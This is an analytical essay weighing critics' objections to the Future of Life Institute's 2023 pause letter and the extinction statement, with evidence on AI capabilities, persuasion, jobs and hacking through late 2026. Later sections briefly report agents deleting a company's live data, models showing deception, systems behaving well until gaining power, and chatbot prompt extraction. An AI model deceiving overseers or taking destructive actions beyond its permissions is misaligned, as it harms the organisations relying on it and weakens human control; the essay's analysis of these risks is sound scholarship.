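The four, like Bender in her thread, did not say whether laboratories should pause. They objected to treating the speed of the race as the only thing to decide, because they saw the race itself as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive".

### What the 2021 paper argued

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models had become too big. Google's BERT, which they dated to 2019, had 340 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Google's Switch-C, released in 2021, had nearly 1.6 trillion.

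"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first discussed environmental harm. It cited one training procedure that emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person emits about 5 tonnes a year. It asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, who may lose their country to the sea, to suffer this harm for models that mostly serve English speakers. It then discussed the training data. OpenAI had collected the text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men.

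Bender and colleagues' best-known argument is that people look for meaning and intention in any text in their own language, so they may find both in fluent text from a program that has neither. In their example from machine translation, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. They also described an experiment in which GPT-3 wrote as a conspiracy theorist, and warned that extremists could use such text to fill recruitment forums cheaply.

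Bender and colleagues never discuss losing control of a machine, but they warn that applications designed to mimic humans convincingly "bring risk of extreme harms". They ask whether developers could watermark generated text and whether policy could regulate its use.

### Did the footnote mislead readers?

FLI placed its first footnote after the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". The footnote lists twelve works alphabetically, so *Stochastic Parrots* comes first because of Bender's surname, though PC Gamer called it one of the letter's primary sources. Three of the twelve are about language models, and a fourth, by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, covers existing and near-term AI more broadly. Most of the others are about aligning or controlling more capable machines, and one is a book by FLI's president, Max Tegmark.

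Bender objected in her thread that *Stochastic Parrots* is about large language models, not hypothetical systems with human-competitive intelligence. She was right about the paper, in which she and her colleagues argued that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when models pass tests of comprehension. They wanted researchers to put such successes in context to reduce hype.

FLI could have defended itself by pointing to a later passage in the letter, where it cites GPT-4 as evidence that contemporary systems are "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". If GPT-4 belongs to the class of systems FLI was warning about, research on language models is research on early members of that class.

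The trouble with this defence is that some of the harms in the paper depend on the models not being competent. Suppose someone writes that powerful herbal remedies can endanger patients, and cites a study of patients who came to harm because they trusted a herb that did nothing. The study shows that the herb is dangerous, but only because it isn't powerful. Similarly, Bender and colleagues thought people would come to harm by crediting language models with an understanding the models lacked. Other dangers in the paper fit FLI's sentence better. Propaganda mass-produced for extremists would be no safer if a more intelligent model wrote it, and the paper reports that larger models are more likely than smaller ones to reveal personal information from their training data.

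Tegmark defended the citation by telling Reuters that FLI cites people only as supporters of the specific sentence, not of the whole letter. The rule is reasonable, but FLI broke it. The *Stochastic Parrots* authors would endorse a sentence saying that language models can pose serious risks, but they did not endorse one about "human-competitive intelligence", which they thought exaggerated what such systems can do. FLI did not misquote them or invent a finding, but the citation was misleading because a reader who did not know the paper would have assumed they supported the whole sentence. FLI could have avoided the problem by deleting three words and writing that AI systems can pose profound risks.

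Shiri Dori-Hacohen made a similar complaint, but her case is weaker because FLI's citation misrepresented her paper's topic more than its outlook. According to Fox Business, she agreed with some of the letter but not with FLI's use of her research. Her paper with Benjamin Bucknall describes routes to catastrophe that "do not presuppose hypothetical future AI capabilities", so it is not evidence about human-competitive systems either. But they also wrote that they did not deny the risks from human-level AI, and they hoped to bring the study of existential risk closer to the study of present harms.

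Their paper would have been more useful to FLI as a citation for its claim of an "out-of-control race", for which FLI cited nothing. They suggested that a sense of competing in an AI arms race could weaken international cooperation and discourage safety precautions. This is close to the worry behind FLI's claim, although they were writing mainly about states and FLI about companies.

Dori-Hacohen also told Reuters that it was "pretty rich" for Elon Musk to sign a letter about propaganda, given reports that misinformation had risen on Twitter since he bought it. Twitter was about to charge researchers for access to its data, which she said had affected her lab's work on misinformation. This is a fair reason to doubt Musk's commitment, but the danger of AI-generated propaganda does not depend on his sincerity.

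Reuters reported that four experts had expressed concern after FLI cited their work. Three of them had co-written one paper, so the complaints concerned two of the twelve cited works. Dan Hendrycks, whose research FLI also cited, stood by the letter.

### "Digital minds" and who is responsible

The four authors argued that FLI's language "inflates the capabilities of automated systems and anthropomorphizes them", and that it deceives people into thinking there is a sentient being behind synthetic media. FLI did write that laboratories were racing to develop "digital minds", so denying that such minds exist or are coming responds to what the letter said. But the letter does not mention sentience. A reader might infer it from "minds", or from FLI's wish for AI that is "loyal", a word Bender also singled out.

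The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) case for a pause does not depend on the phrase "digital minds". Three paragraphs after using it, FLI describes what the race is producing as "unpredictable black-box models". Replacing "digital minds" with "models" throughout would remove a questionable description without changing the argument about unpredictability and control. Whether those models could become as capable as FLI feared is a separate dispute.

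The authors also warned that such language lures people into trusting ChatGPT uncritically. This objection to the language's effects is plausible, since *Stochastic Parrots* had explained why people read intention into fluent text, but they gave no evidence that a letter warning people about AI would make them trust it more. FLI knew of the general danger. Its FAQ cited the suicide of a person who had been exchanging messages with a chatbot, and put "conversation" in quotation marks.

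The *Stochastic Parrots* authors wrote that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". FLI did not claim otherwise. It asked for "liability for AI-caused harm", which Bender thought made it sound as if nobody had decided to deploy the system. But lawyers talk about liability for injuries caused by dogs, and they mean the liability of people. FLI's phrase at most faintly implies that people are not responsible, so the objection to it is weak.

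The criticism does expose a gap in FLI's proposal, which did not say who should be liable. A liability law has to settle this first when one company trains a model, another builds a product with it and a third uses the product to reject job applicants. The *Stochastic Parrots* authors at least specified the companies that build and deploy generative systems.

One can also hold AI builders accountable while worrying that they will lose control of their systems. A chemical company is responsible for a leak even if it cannot stop it, and the fact that it cannot is a good reason to inspect the plant beforehand.

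### The harms that FLI left out

Critics who complained that FLI had ignored present harms were objecting to what the letter implied, because they took its silence as a sign of FLI's priorities. They were right about exploited labour and data theft, which FLI did not mention. Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies existential risk, made the same point to Popular Science and referred to reports that contractors in Kenya had received poverty-level wages for reviewing graphic material to improve ChatGPT.

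But Gebru and colleagues were wrong to claim that the letter addressed *none* of the harms on their list, because it did address synthetic media. FLI asked about propaganda and proposed watermarking, which Gebru and colleagues had praised in their second paragraph. FLI also touched on the third harm, the concentration of power. It did not want technology leaders to make decisions for everyone, and it expected disruption to democracy, but it did not discuss inequality.

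The statement also criticises the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for offering a fantasy of either utopia or apocalypse, with a future that is "flourishing" or "potentially catastrophic". In the letter, only "flourishing" describes AI. FLI used "potentially catastrophic" for "other technologies" on which it said society had already "hit pause", including eugenics. The researchers had read that passage carefully, because they objected in a footnote that eugenics is a real and harmful practice that continues today, not merely a potential catastrophe. They were right about eugenics, but by applying the phrase to an AI future, they quoted FLI as saying something it had only implied.

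FLI's letter did imply that AI might be catastrophic. Its next sentence, "We can do so here", makes little sense otherwise. The authors could have made the same objection accurately by writing that FLI had compared AI to potentially catastrophic technologies.

They also rejected what they took to be FLI's message that people must "adapt" to a future that technology companies have already determined. FLI does refer to the disruptions that AI "will cause", and it hopes that a long AI summer will give society "a chance to adapt". Read alone, these passages support the criticism, but the rest of the letter is harder to reconcile with it, since an organisation that thought the future of AI was predetermined would have had no reason to ask anyone to stop.

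### Longtermism and the TESCREAL argument

The authors' remarks about longtermism are an objection to FLI itself. FLI's letter did not mention future generations, space colonies or trillions of digital people, and its argument for a pause does not depend on them. The signatories included two men whose careers do not suggest that they signed for the sake of the distant future. Daron Acemoglu is an economist known for his work on institutions and inequality, and Marc Rotenberg is the president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which asked the US Federal Trade Commission in the same week to stop new GPT releases.

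FLI's ideology could still affect how a reader should weigh the warning. As Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen explain, researchers on existential risk often argue that preventing an enormous loss is extremely valuable even if the loss is very unlikely. Someone who counts all possible future people might put a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe above every present harm, while someone who counts only the living probably would not. At one in ten, both would have reason to worry. FLI gave no probability, so a reader who rejects longtermism cannot tell from the letter whether the danger is large enough to deserve priority. That is a gap in the letter, but calling FLI longtermist does not show that the danger is small.

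Torres gave Popular Science a historical version of the objection, saying that longtermists promoted artificial general intelligence (AGI) as humanity's saviour, billionaires believed them, and companies set out to build it. According to Torres, the people who had started the excitement then panicked because progress was too fast.

Gebru and Torres later developed this into a broader argument in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Members of these overlapping movements hope to enhance human beings with technology, expect machines to surpass us, or try to calculate how to do the most good. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements inherited their ideals from twentieth-century eugenics and are the reason so many AI researchers treat AGI as a goal that needs no defence.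 One link they cite is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society.

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh had already replied to earlier versions in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They objected that the acronym groups movements with very different politics into a single reactionary project. Hughes is himself a left-wing transhumanist. A simpler reply is that the origin of an idea does not settle whether it is true. The eugenicists Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed much of modern statistics, but that does not make correlation coefficients less reliable.

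Gebru and Torres use the TESCREAL beliefs to explain both why some people race to build AGI and why others want to stop them, so knowing that FLI holds those beliefs does not help us judge whether the pause letter's request was a good one. They could answer that they are really criticizing an assumption both groups share, that AGI is achievable and will decide humanity's future. But they would then need evidence about what AI can do, which a history of eugenics cannot provide.

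Their paper also makes an engineering argument that does not depend on the history. Engineers can test a system built for a defined task, such as translating speech, because they know what it is supposed to do. Nobody has specified what an AGI is supposed to do, so Gebru and Torres think nobody can properly test one for safety. If they are right, no protocol could make such a system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and a pause on FLI's terms would never end. Although they are fierce critics of the letter, Gebru and Torres make a stronger case against building AGI here than FLI did.

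### What both sides wanted

FLI and its critics agreed on a good deal, although their proposals differ in detail.

| Subject | FLI's letter | Bender's thread, the joint statement and the 2021 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media | Watermarks and records of origin | The same, with a legal requirement to tell people when media are synthetic |
| Liability | For "AI-caused harm" | For the companies that build and deploy the systems |
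| Regulation | New authorities, audits and certification | Disclosure of training data and model designs, and action against exploitative labour practices |
| Ever larger models | A pause of at least six months | Research that does not depend on ever larger models |
| Public funding | Technical AI safety | First, research on how the systems affect people |
| Who decides | Not "unelected tech leaders" | Not academics tied to Silicon Valley either; affected people should have a say |

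The proposals in the second-to-last row conflict, because the same money cannot go to two fields. In most of the other rows, one side asks for more detail or an extra measure. For example, a law could require both watermarks and the disclosure of training data.

The critics are partly responsible for the impression that they disagreed with everything. Gebru and colleagues mentioned the shared recommendations in a subordinate clause and used the main clause to say that hype had overshadowed them. Editors then emphasized the conflict in their headlines. Reuters wrote that experts "disown" the campaign, Fox Business that experts "slam" the letter, and PC Gamer that it was "getting blasted". PC Gamer's article also said that the researchers still wanted the approach to AI to change dramatically, and Fox Business quoted the full sentence about agreement.

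FLI also made the overlap between the letter and its critics harder to notice. It put watermarking and liability near the end, after the call for a pause and the passage on nonhuman minds, which were the parts most people heard about. It cited the *Stochastic Parrots* paper for a sentence its authors rejected, when it could have credited them with a policy they had raised two years earlier. If FLI had consulted Bender or Gebru on the draft, as it did Bengio and Russell, it would probably have learned of the problem with the footnote before publication.

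But the two sides also wanted these policies for different reasons. For FLI, regulation was partly a way to prepare for systems more powerful than GPT-4. For the *Stochastic Parrots* authors, it was a way to restrain companies that were already doing harm, and they thought talk of more powerful systems made those companies look more impressive than they were. Such different reasons make people unlikely to sign the same letter, even if they would vote for the same law.

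In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute replied that present harms and the dangers of more powerful AI "are not mutually exclusive challenges". It pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and Liability Directive, and for the Federal Trade Commission's action against misleading claims about AI, a measure against hype. This answers the charge that FLI opposed work on present harms, but not the complaint that the letter left most of them out. Two compatible causes may also still compete for newspaper space and legislators' time, and neither side offered evidence in March about whether these two did.

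### The reissue in May

When the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published the extinction statement on 30 May, DAIR recirculated its March reply to the pause letter, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. The pause letter came from a different organisation, and much of the reply did not fit the new statement.

The CAIS statement did not mention digital minds, human-competitive intelligence, a flourishing future or the need to adapt, so the objections to those phrases did not apply to it. Applying the remarks about FLI's ideology to CAIS would have required separate evidence. The critics had agreed with the pause letter on policy, but the CAIS statement proposed no policies.

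The point about agency survived only in a weak form. "Extinction from AI" could mean that machines act against us or that people use machines to kill, and CAIS did not say which. It compared the risk to both nuclear war, which people order, and pandemics, which often start without anyone deciding to cause them.

Two of the March points also applied to the extinction statement. The CAIS sentence does not mention present harms, although the preamble above it calls other risks from AI important and urgent. The demand that companies answer for their products had become more relevant, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed the pause letter but signed the extinction statement, which contained no specific demands on them. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at DAIR, told Popular Science that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and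 that it distracted the public and regulators from concrete harms. Hendrycks, who ran CAIS, replied much as FLI had, saying it would be reckless to attend only to present harms and also reckless to ignore them.

In a summary of the March reply quoted by Popular Science, DAIR said that the harms of AI "are real and present" and that regulation should focus on transparency, accountability and labour practices. Someone could accept all of this and still sign the CAIS statement that reducing the risk of extinction should be *a* priority. The two positions conflict only if "focus" means regulators should do nothing else.

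Later in 2023, Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, replied in Scientific American to the extinction statement. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care, and called these the real threat of AI, in contrast to its "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". By calling that potential "imagined", they deny what the CAIS sentence takes for granted, which is a more direct objection to the text than anything in the March reply. To support it, they would need to argue that future systems could not cause extinction. The harms they list are serious, but they are not evidence about that either way.

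## Did the letters exaggerate what AI could do?

In March 2023, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case that FLI had exaggerated. Their reply to the pause letter, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, appeared in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They agreed with FLI that misinformation, safety and the effect on work were three of the main risks of AI, but thought that in each case FLI had chosen a speculative version of the danger and ignored the version that was already hurting people.

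### Three pairs of harms

Kapoor and Narayanan took FLI's concern about misinformation to mean that malicious people would use language models to mass-produce propaganda. They answered that disinformation is easy to write but hard to get in front of readers. Capable open models had been available for some time, and Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no prominent disinformation campaign that used them. They worried more about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated systems. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them.

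FLI's question covered more than deliberate deception. FLI asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with "propaganda and untruth", and bad advice about loans is untruth even if nobody meant to deceive. FLI also wanted researchers to make existing systems more accurate. AI Snake Oil did have a point about the word "propaganda", which suggests someone with a motive.

Kapoor and Narayanan's criticism fits the letter less well on jobs. Their heading for the speculative harm, "LLMs will obsolete all jobs", turned FLI's undated question about what people should choose into a prediction about one kind of program, large language models (LLMs). They thought the real harm was that AI would shift power from workers to a few companies. Like the *Stochastic Parrots* authors, they mentioned artists whose work companies had taken and workers paid less than two dollars an hour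 to filter toxic material for ChatGPT.

The charge of exaggeration fits better near the end of the letter, where the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote of the "dramatic economic and political disruptions" that AI "will cause". FLI did not hedge this prediction or cite a source for it there.

Kapoor and Narayanan contrasted FLI's last two questions, about nonhuman minds and the loss of control of civilisation, with security flaws in existing products. Users had already extracted confidential details from almost every released chatbot. Once developers connected chatbots to other software, attackers might use them to steal personal data or shut down systems, or might release a worm that spreads from one AI assistant to the next, even if the models became no more capable.

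This comparison shows that some dangers were closer than others, but not that FLI overstated the distant ones. FLI wrote only that nonhuman minds "might eventually" replace us. A critic can think a risk deserves less attention without thinking anyone has described it inaccurately. Most of the essay's three pairs are about priorities, and a reader could accept them all without finding any exaggeration in the letter.

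The charge of exaggeration rests mainly on a shorter passage about "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps to advertise it. AI Snake Oil applied it to FLI's assertion that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". Kapoor and Narayanan complained that FLI had taken OpenAI's claims at face value. Bender also saw criti-hype in the letter.

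### What the evidence could support in March 2023

Neither of FLI's two sources for the sentence was independent. OpenAI wrote the technical report on its own product, and *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* was written by researchers at Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI. The researchers used an early version of GPT-4 that outsiders could not examine, and they admitted that their approach was somewhat subjective and informal. By the date on the letter, GPT-4 had been public for eight days, so others had had little time to test it.

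The exam scores had drawn the most attention, and people doubted them for several reasons. One was contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains the exam questions, so the model may be recalling answers instead of working them out. OpenAI found none of the bar exam questions in its training data, but it found 39 per cent of those on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. When OpenAI estimated scores from the uncontaminated questions alone, the text-only model's LSAT score rose from 161 to 167, while the score on the mathematics part of the SAT, a university admission test, fell from 700 to 690. Contamination of the kind OpenAI looked for therefore does not explain the results. But OpenAI searched for matching strings of text, which could miss reworded questions.

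The claim that GPT-4 had scored in the top tenth of bar exam candidates was weaker, because a percentile depends on the comparison group. Eric Martínez re-analysed the result later in 2023 and put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people who took the exam in July and the 45th percentile of qualified lawyers, according to *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025). On the written parts, it ranked at the 15th percentile of qualified lawyers. GPT-4 still ranked near the middle of qualified lawyers overall, which makes it competitive with them at the exam, so the correction weakens OpenAI's top-tenth claim more than FLI's use of the word "human-competitive".

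A more serious problem, which would have remained even if GPT-4 had come top, is the exam's construct validity, meaning whether it measures what people use it to measure. An employer can learn something about a human candidate from a bar exam because someone who has learned enough law to pass can usually also read a client's letter, notice that a document is missing, and remember what the client said a few days earlier. Examiners can take these abilities for granted in a person, so they do not test them, but a language model may lack them. Kapoor and Narayanan added in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that the exam puts too much weight on retrieving and applying memorised information, which is what language models are good at.

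The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered the charge of hype in its FAQ on 31 March. It said it was assuming that AGI was possible and would arrive sooner than many had expected, and admitted, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this." But in the same answer it called current systems "already human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks". This was a stronger claim than the letter's, which said systems were "becoming" human-competitive, and FLI offered no new evidence for it.

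The FAQ's best example of danger involved a specialized model, not one with general ability. In 2022, researchers showed that a model designed to generate medicines could generate new biochemical weapons instead. FLI could have based its warning on cases like this and left out the disputed sentence.

The evidence supported a narrower claim, that GPT-4 rivalled people on many written tests and had improved quickly on the model before it. FLI could reasonably guess from this that AI was becoming competitive at general tasks, but it presented the guess as a fact. Kapoor and Narayanan were right to object, although the exaggeration was modest.

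### The extinction statement needs a different objection

The CAIS statement made no claim about what AI could do in 2023, so it could only have exaggerated in what it presupposed or implied about the future. Critics who pointed to GPT-4's errors therefore had poor evidence of exaggeration. Defenders who treated GPT-4's rapid progress as proof of the statement made the same mistake, since neither rapid progress nor good exam results shows that extinction is possible. Settling the question requires an argument about how a more capable system would gain power over people and why they could not stop it. Kapoor and Narayanan later offered reasons to think that this would not happen.

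### What had come true by late 2026

Whether FLI had good evidence for its claim in March 2023 is a separate question from whether AI did become competitive with people at general tasks, because a claim can be badly supported when someone makes it and still turn out to be true.

By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Agents are programs that carry out many steps towards a goal with little supervision. In May, Google said that a team of them had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined the announcement in AI as Normal Technology (2026), the pair's renamed newsletter. They objected that the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code, so nobody could tell whether the agents had copied existing work.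 But they accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

Progress in mathematics was more dramatic. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours and that a computer had checked the proof. Two months earlier, Narayanan had said in a keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the great "Eureka moments" of science. He meant surprising connections between unrelated fields, which a proof need not contain, but his claim was still hard to defend by the autumn.

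That same September, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but considered this only a proxy for understanding, which they saw as the real aim of mathematics. Their objection resembles the complaint about the bar exam, though almost no human could solve these problems.

Narayanan's strongest evidence on the other side was about reliability. His team tested models from three leading companies, released over about two years, to see whether an agent gives the same result each time, handles small changes, detects when it has failed, and fails in ways that people can repair. The models' accuracy rose sharply over that period, but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. He illustrated the difference with an agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the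 time. If it always succeeds at the same tasks, an employer can give it those, but if it might fail at any task without warning, the employer can hardly use it unsupervised.

This finding counts against calling the agents human-competitive, since most employers expect more consistency from their staff. But it supports another claim in the pause letter, that nobody can "reliably control" these systems. Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence that the agents are weak therefore partly supports FLI's concern about machines that are both powerful and unpredictable.

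Models also still made things up, as Kapoor and Narayanan had warned in 2023. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measured how often they guess when they do not know a fact. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly. A user will therefore often receive a confident error instead of an admission of ignorance, though the figure is not the share of all its answers that were wrong. A month earlier, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* had given a figure of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so developers can evidently reduce the problem a great deal.

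On balance, FLI's sentence about general tasks had come true by late 2026 for work that people can specify clearly and check. Narayanan, who had written with Kapoor in 2023 of "fever dreams about AGI", partly agreed. He told an audience in July that in one sense he accepted the claim that AGI was already here, because existing models could transform the economy over the coming decades even if they never improved.

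### Propaganda, jobs and hacking

Later evidence on propaganda supports each side on a different point. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a person or an AI system, and rate it again. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, although the debaters included four world champions, had chosen the issues and had spent about eight hours on paid research. In a separate test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

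AI's advantage in persuasion seems to have come from how much information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters they had coached. Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. FLI's worry about "untruth" therefore has more evidence behind it than it did in 2023.

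But persuasion requires an audience, and a later experiment supports Kapoor and Narayanan's point about distribution. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support for a specific proposal had shifted by about 1 percentage point, which the researchers could not distinguish from no effect. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly shifted support by 21 points.

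The main obstacle was that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had had a conversation that mentioned it, so Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to make it come up more often. Even then, 40 per cent never encountered it. The effects of open persuasion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

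Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. The donation experiment does not refute this. Kapoor and Narayanan had said a year earlier that gifts to charity were a poor test, because people often make them voluntarily, so they did not invent the exception to explain away the result. But the exception makes their prediction narrow, and a campaign that wants votes or donations does not need to persuade anyone to act against their interests.

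FLI's prediction of dramatic economic disruption is harder to judge. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had gained 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from people employers never hired. The researchers named AI as a possible cause but did not establish how much of the gap it explained.

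Narayanan doubted that AI was replacing workers. In AI as Normal Technology, he said that in every case of software engineer layoffs he and Kapoor had examined, the company was under financial pressure and found it convenient to blame AI. He also pointed to radiologists, whose numbers have grown even though Geoffrey Hinton predicted about ten years ago that they would be almost extinct within five years. But layoffs don't include people who were never hired, so his evidence does not refute the report on hiring.

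He now takes FLI's question about automation more seriously, at least for the long run. The abstract of a talk he gave in May 2026 (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) calls it "worth taking seriously" that AI might automate most cognitive labour. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes him as saying that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely enough. He expects this to take decades and people to keep unspecified work, such as deciding what to do next. He still rejects the view that all jobs will disappear, but he no longer treats the automation of most present tasks as a distraction.

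Kapoor and Narayanan were right to stress security in 2023, although they warned that people would hack AI assistants, and the attacks that increased in 2026 were by people who used AI to hack other systems. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Many of the attackers relied on cheap open models.

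The rise is some evidence against an argument in the pair's 2024 book, also called *AI Snake Oil*. In a passage quoted in Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, they wrote that AI tools for finding software flaws had, on balance, "improved security, not worsened it", because defenders could use them too. But the British agency also said that the attacks were not novel, only faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. That finding fits the pair's advice to strengthen defences. The attacks give little support to FLI's fear of nonhuman minds, since people chose the targets.

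### Does greater ability mean less control?

FLI wrote in a single sentence that AI systems were becoming human-competitive and asked whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation, but it gave no argument connecting the two. Superhuman ability in one field is not enough to cause a loss of control, since chess programs have been better than every human player for years without threatening anyone. People can also lose control of machines that lack general ability. For example, automated trading programs may have contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices.

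In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan make the argument that their 2023 essay lacked. They compare AI to electricity, which transformed society over decades as people redesigned factories around it. They accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely. But they distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment, and think people can prevent a capable system from acquiring much power. Their methods include audits, monitoring, strict limits on what a system can access, and designs that return it to a safe state when something goes wrong.

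They therefore rely less on alignment, the attempt to make an AI system act as its developers or users intend. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that controlling AI without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". If they are right, FLI could have been wrong about the danger even if it described all of AI's abilities correctly.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan also define "speculative" more exactly than it was used in 2023. They call a risk speculative when we do not know whether the true risk is zero and further research could tell us. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They also consider catastrophic misalignment speculative. In this scenario,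 an advanced AI system causes a disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions.

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe, mainly because organisations test technology on small matters before trusting it with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before they gave it control of anything important. Testing could miss the problem if a system behaved well until it had power. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard this as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

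The asteroid is an odd example to use in arguing that the world should worry less. A 2 per cent chance of impact was an excellent reason to keep measuring, and it would have been reckless to ignore the asteroid because the true risk might turn out to be zero. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the writer Scott Alexander, objects to calling a danger speculative and then giving all speculative dangers a low priority. Kapoor and Narayanan do want more research on such risks, so they disagree with him partly about what else to do while the risks remain uncertain.

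Their position has also become harder to test with evidence about what AI can do. When many readers found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing in 2025, AI as Normal Technology said that this was no reason to adopt its view, and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to abandon it. In the July 2026 keynote, however, Narayanan said he thought the framework would hold unless there was some discontinuity, perhaps through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. He took that possibility seriously but did not expect it to put everyone out of work suddenly, because adopting new technology would still take time.

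Much therefore depends on whether organisations wait for a system to prove itself before they trust it. Narayanan said in the same talk that many companies had rushed to automate their work with agents and were now discovering the problems, including cases where an agent deleted a company's live data. He took this as a sign that businesses learn the limits of unreliable AI. But those companies had given agents access to important data before finding out whether the agents were reliable, and he and Kapoor assume in their argument about the paperclip robot that people will not do this.

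## Why did people sign, and were the warnings a sales pitch?

Many critics who thought the warnings were exaggerated suspected a financial motive, though the *Stochastic Parrots* statement blamed longtermism. They said companies could profit from warnings about AI if these advertised the product, brought in rules that suited large companies, or held OpenAI back while its competitors caught up.

### Three ways to profit from a warning

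The columnist Brian Merchant made the fullest case that fear works as advertising in *Afraid of AI?*, published in the Los Angeles Times on 31 March 2023. Most people had first heard of the pause letter that week. Merchant mentioned the letter, but his target was OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he was "a little bit scared" of the technology, and Merchant asked why he would keep telling the public how much his own product worried him.

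Merchant answered that the worry attracted two kinds of customer. Ordinary people would try a chatbot out of curiosity if they heard that it might change the world. He expected OpenAI to earn most of its money from the second kind, companies, which would buy the chatbot for fear of falling behind. He cited the historian David Noble, who found that the same fear had led managers to automate factories in the 1970s and 1980s.

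Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made a similar argument about the extinction statement in Undark. "Doomsaying is great marketing," he wrote, although he knew many of the signatories and thought most of them were sincere. He added that AI scientists gain too, because their work must be important if it could end humanity. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff wrote that the signatories were "essentially saying 'hold me back!'", as people do when they want to look dangerous without fighting. But he told Popular Science that most of the signatories meant well.

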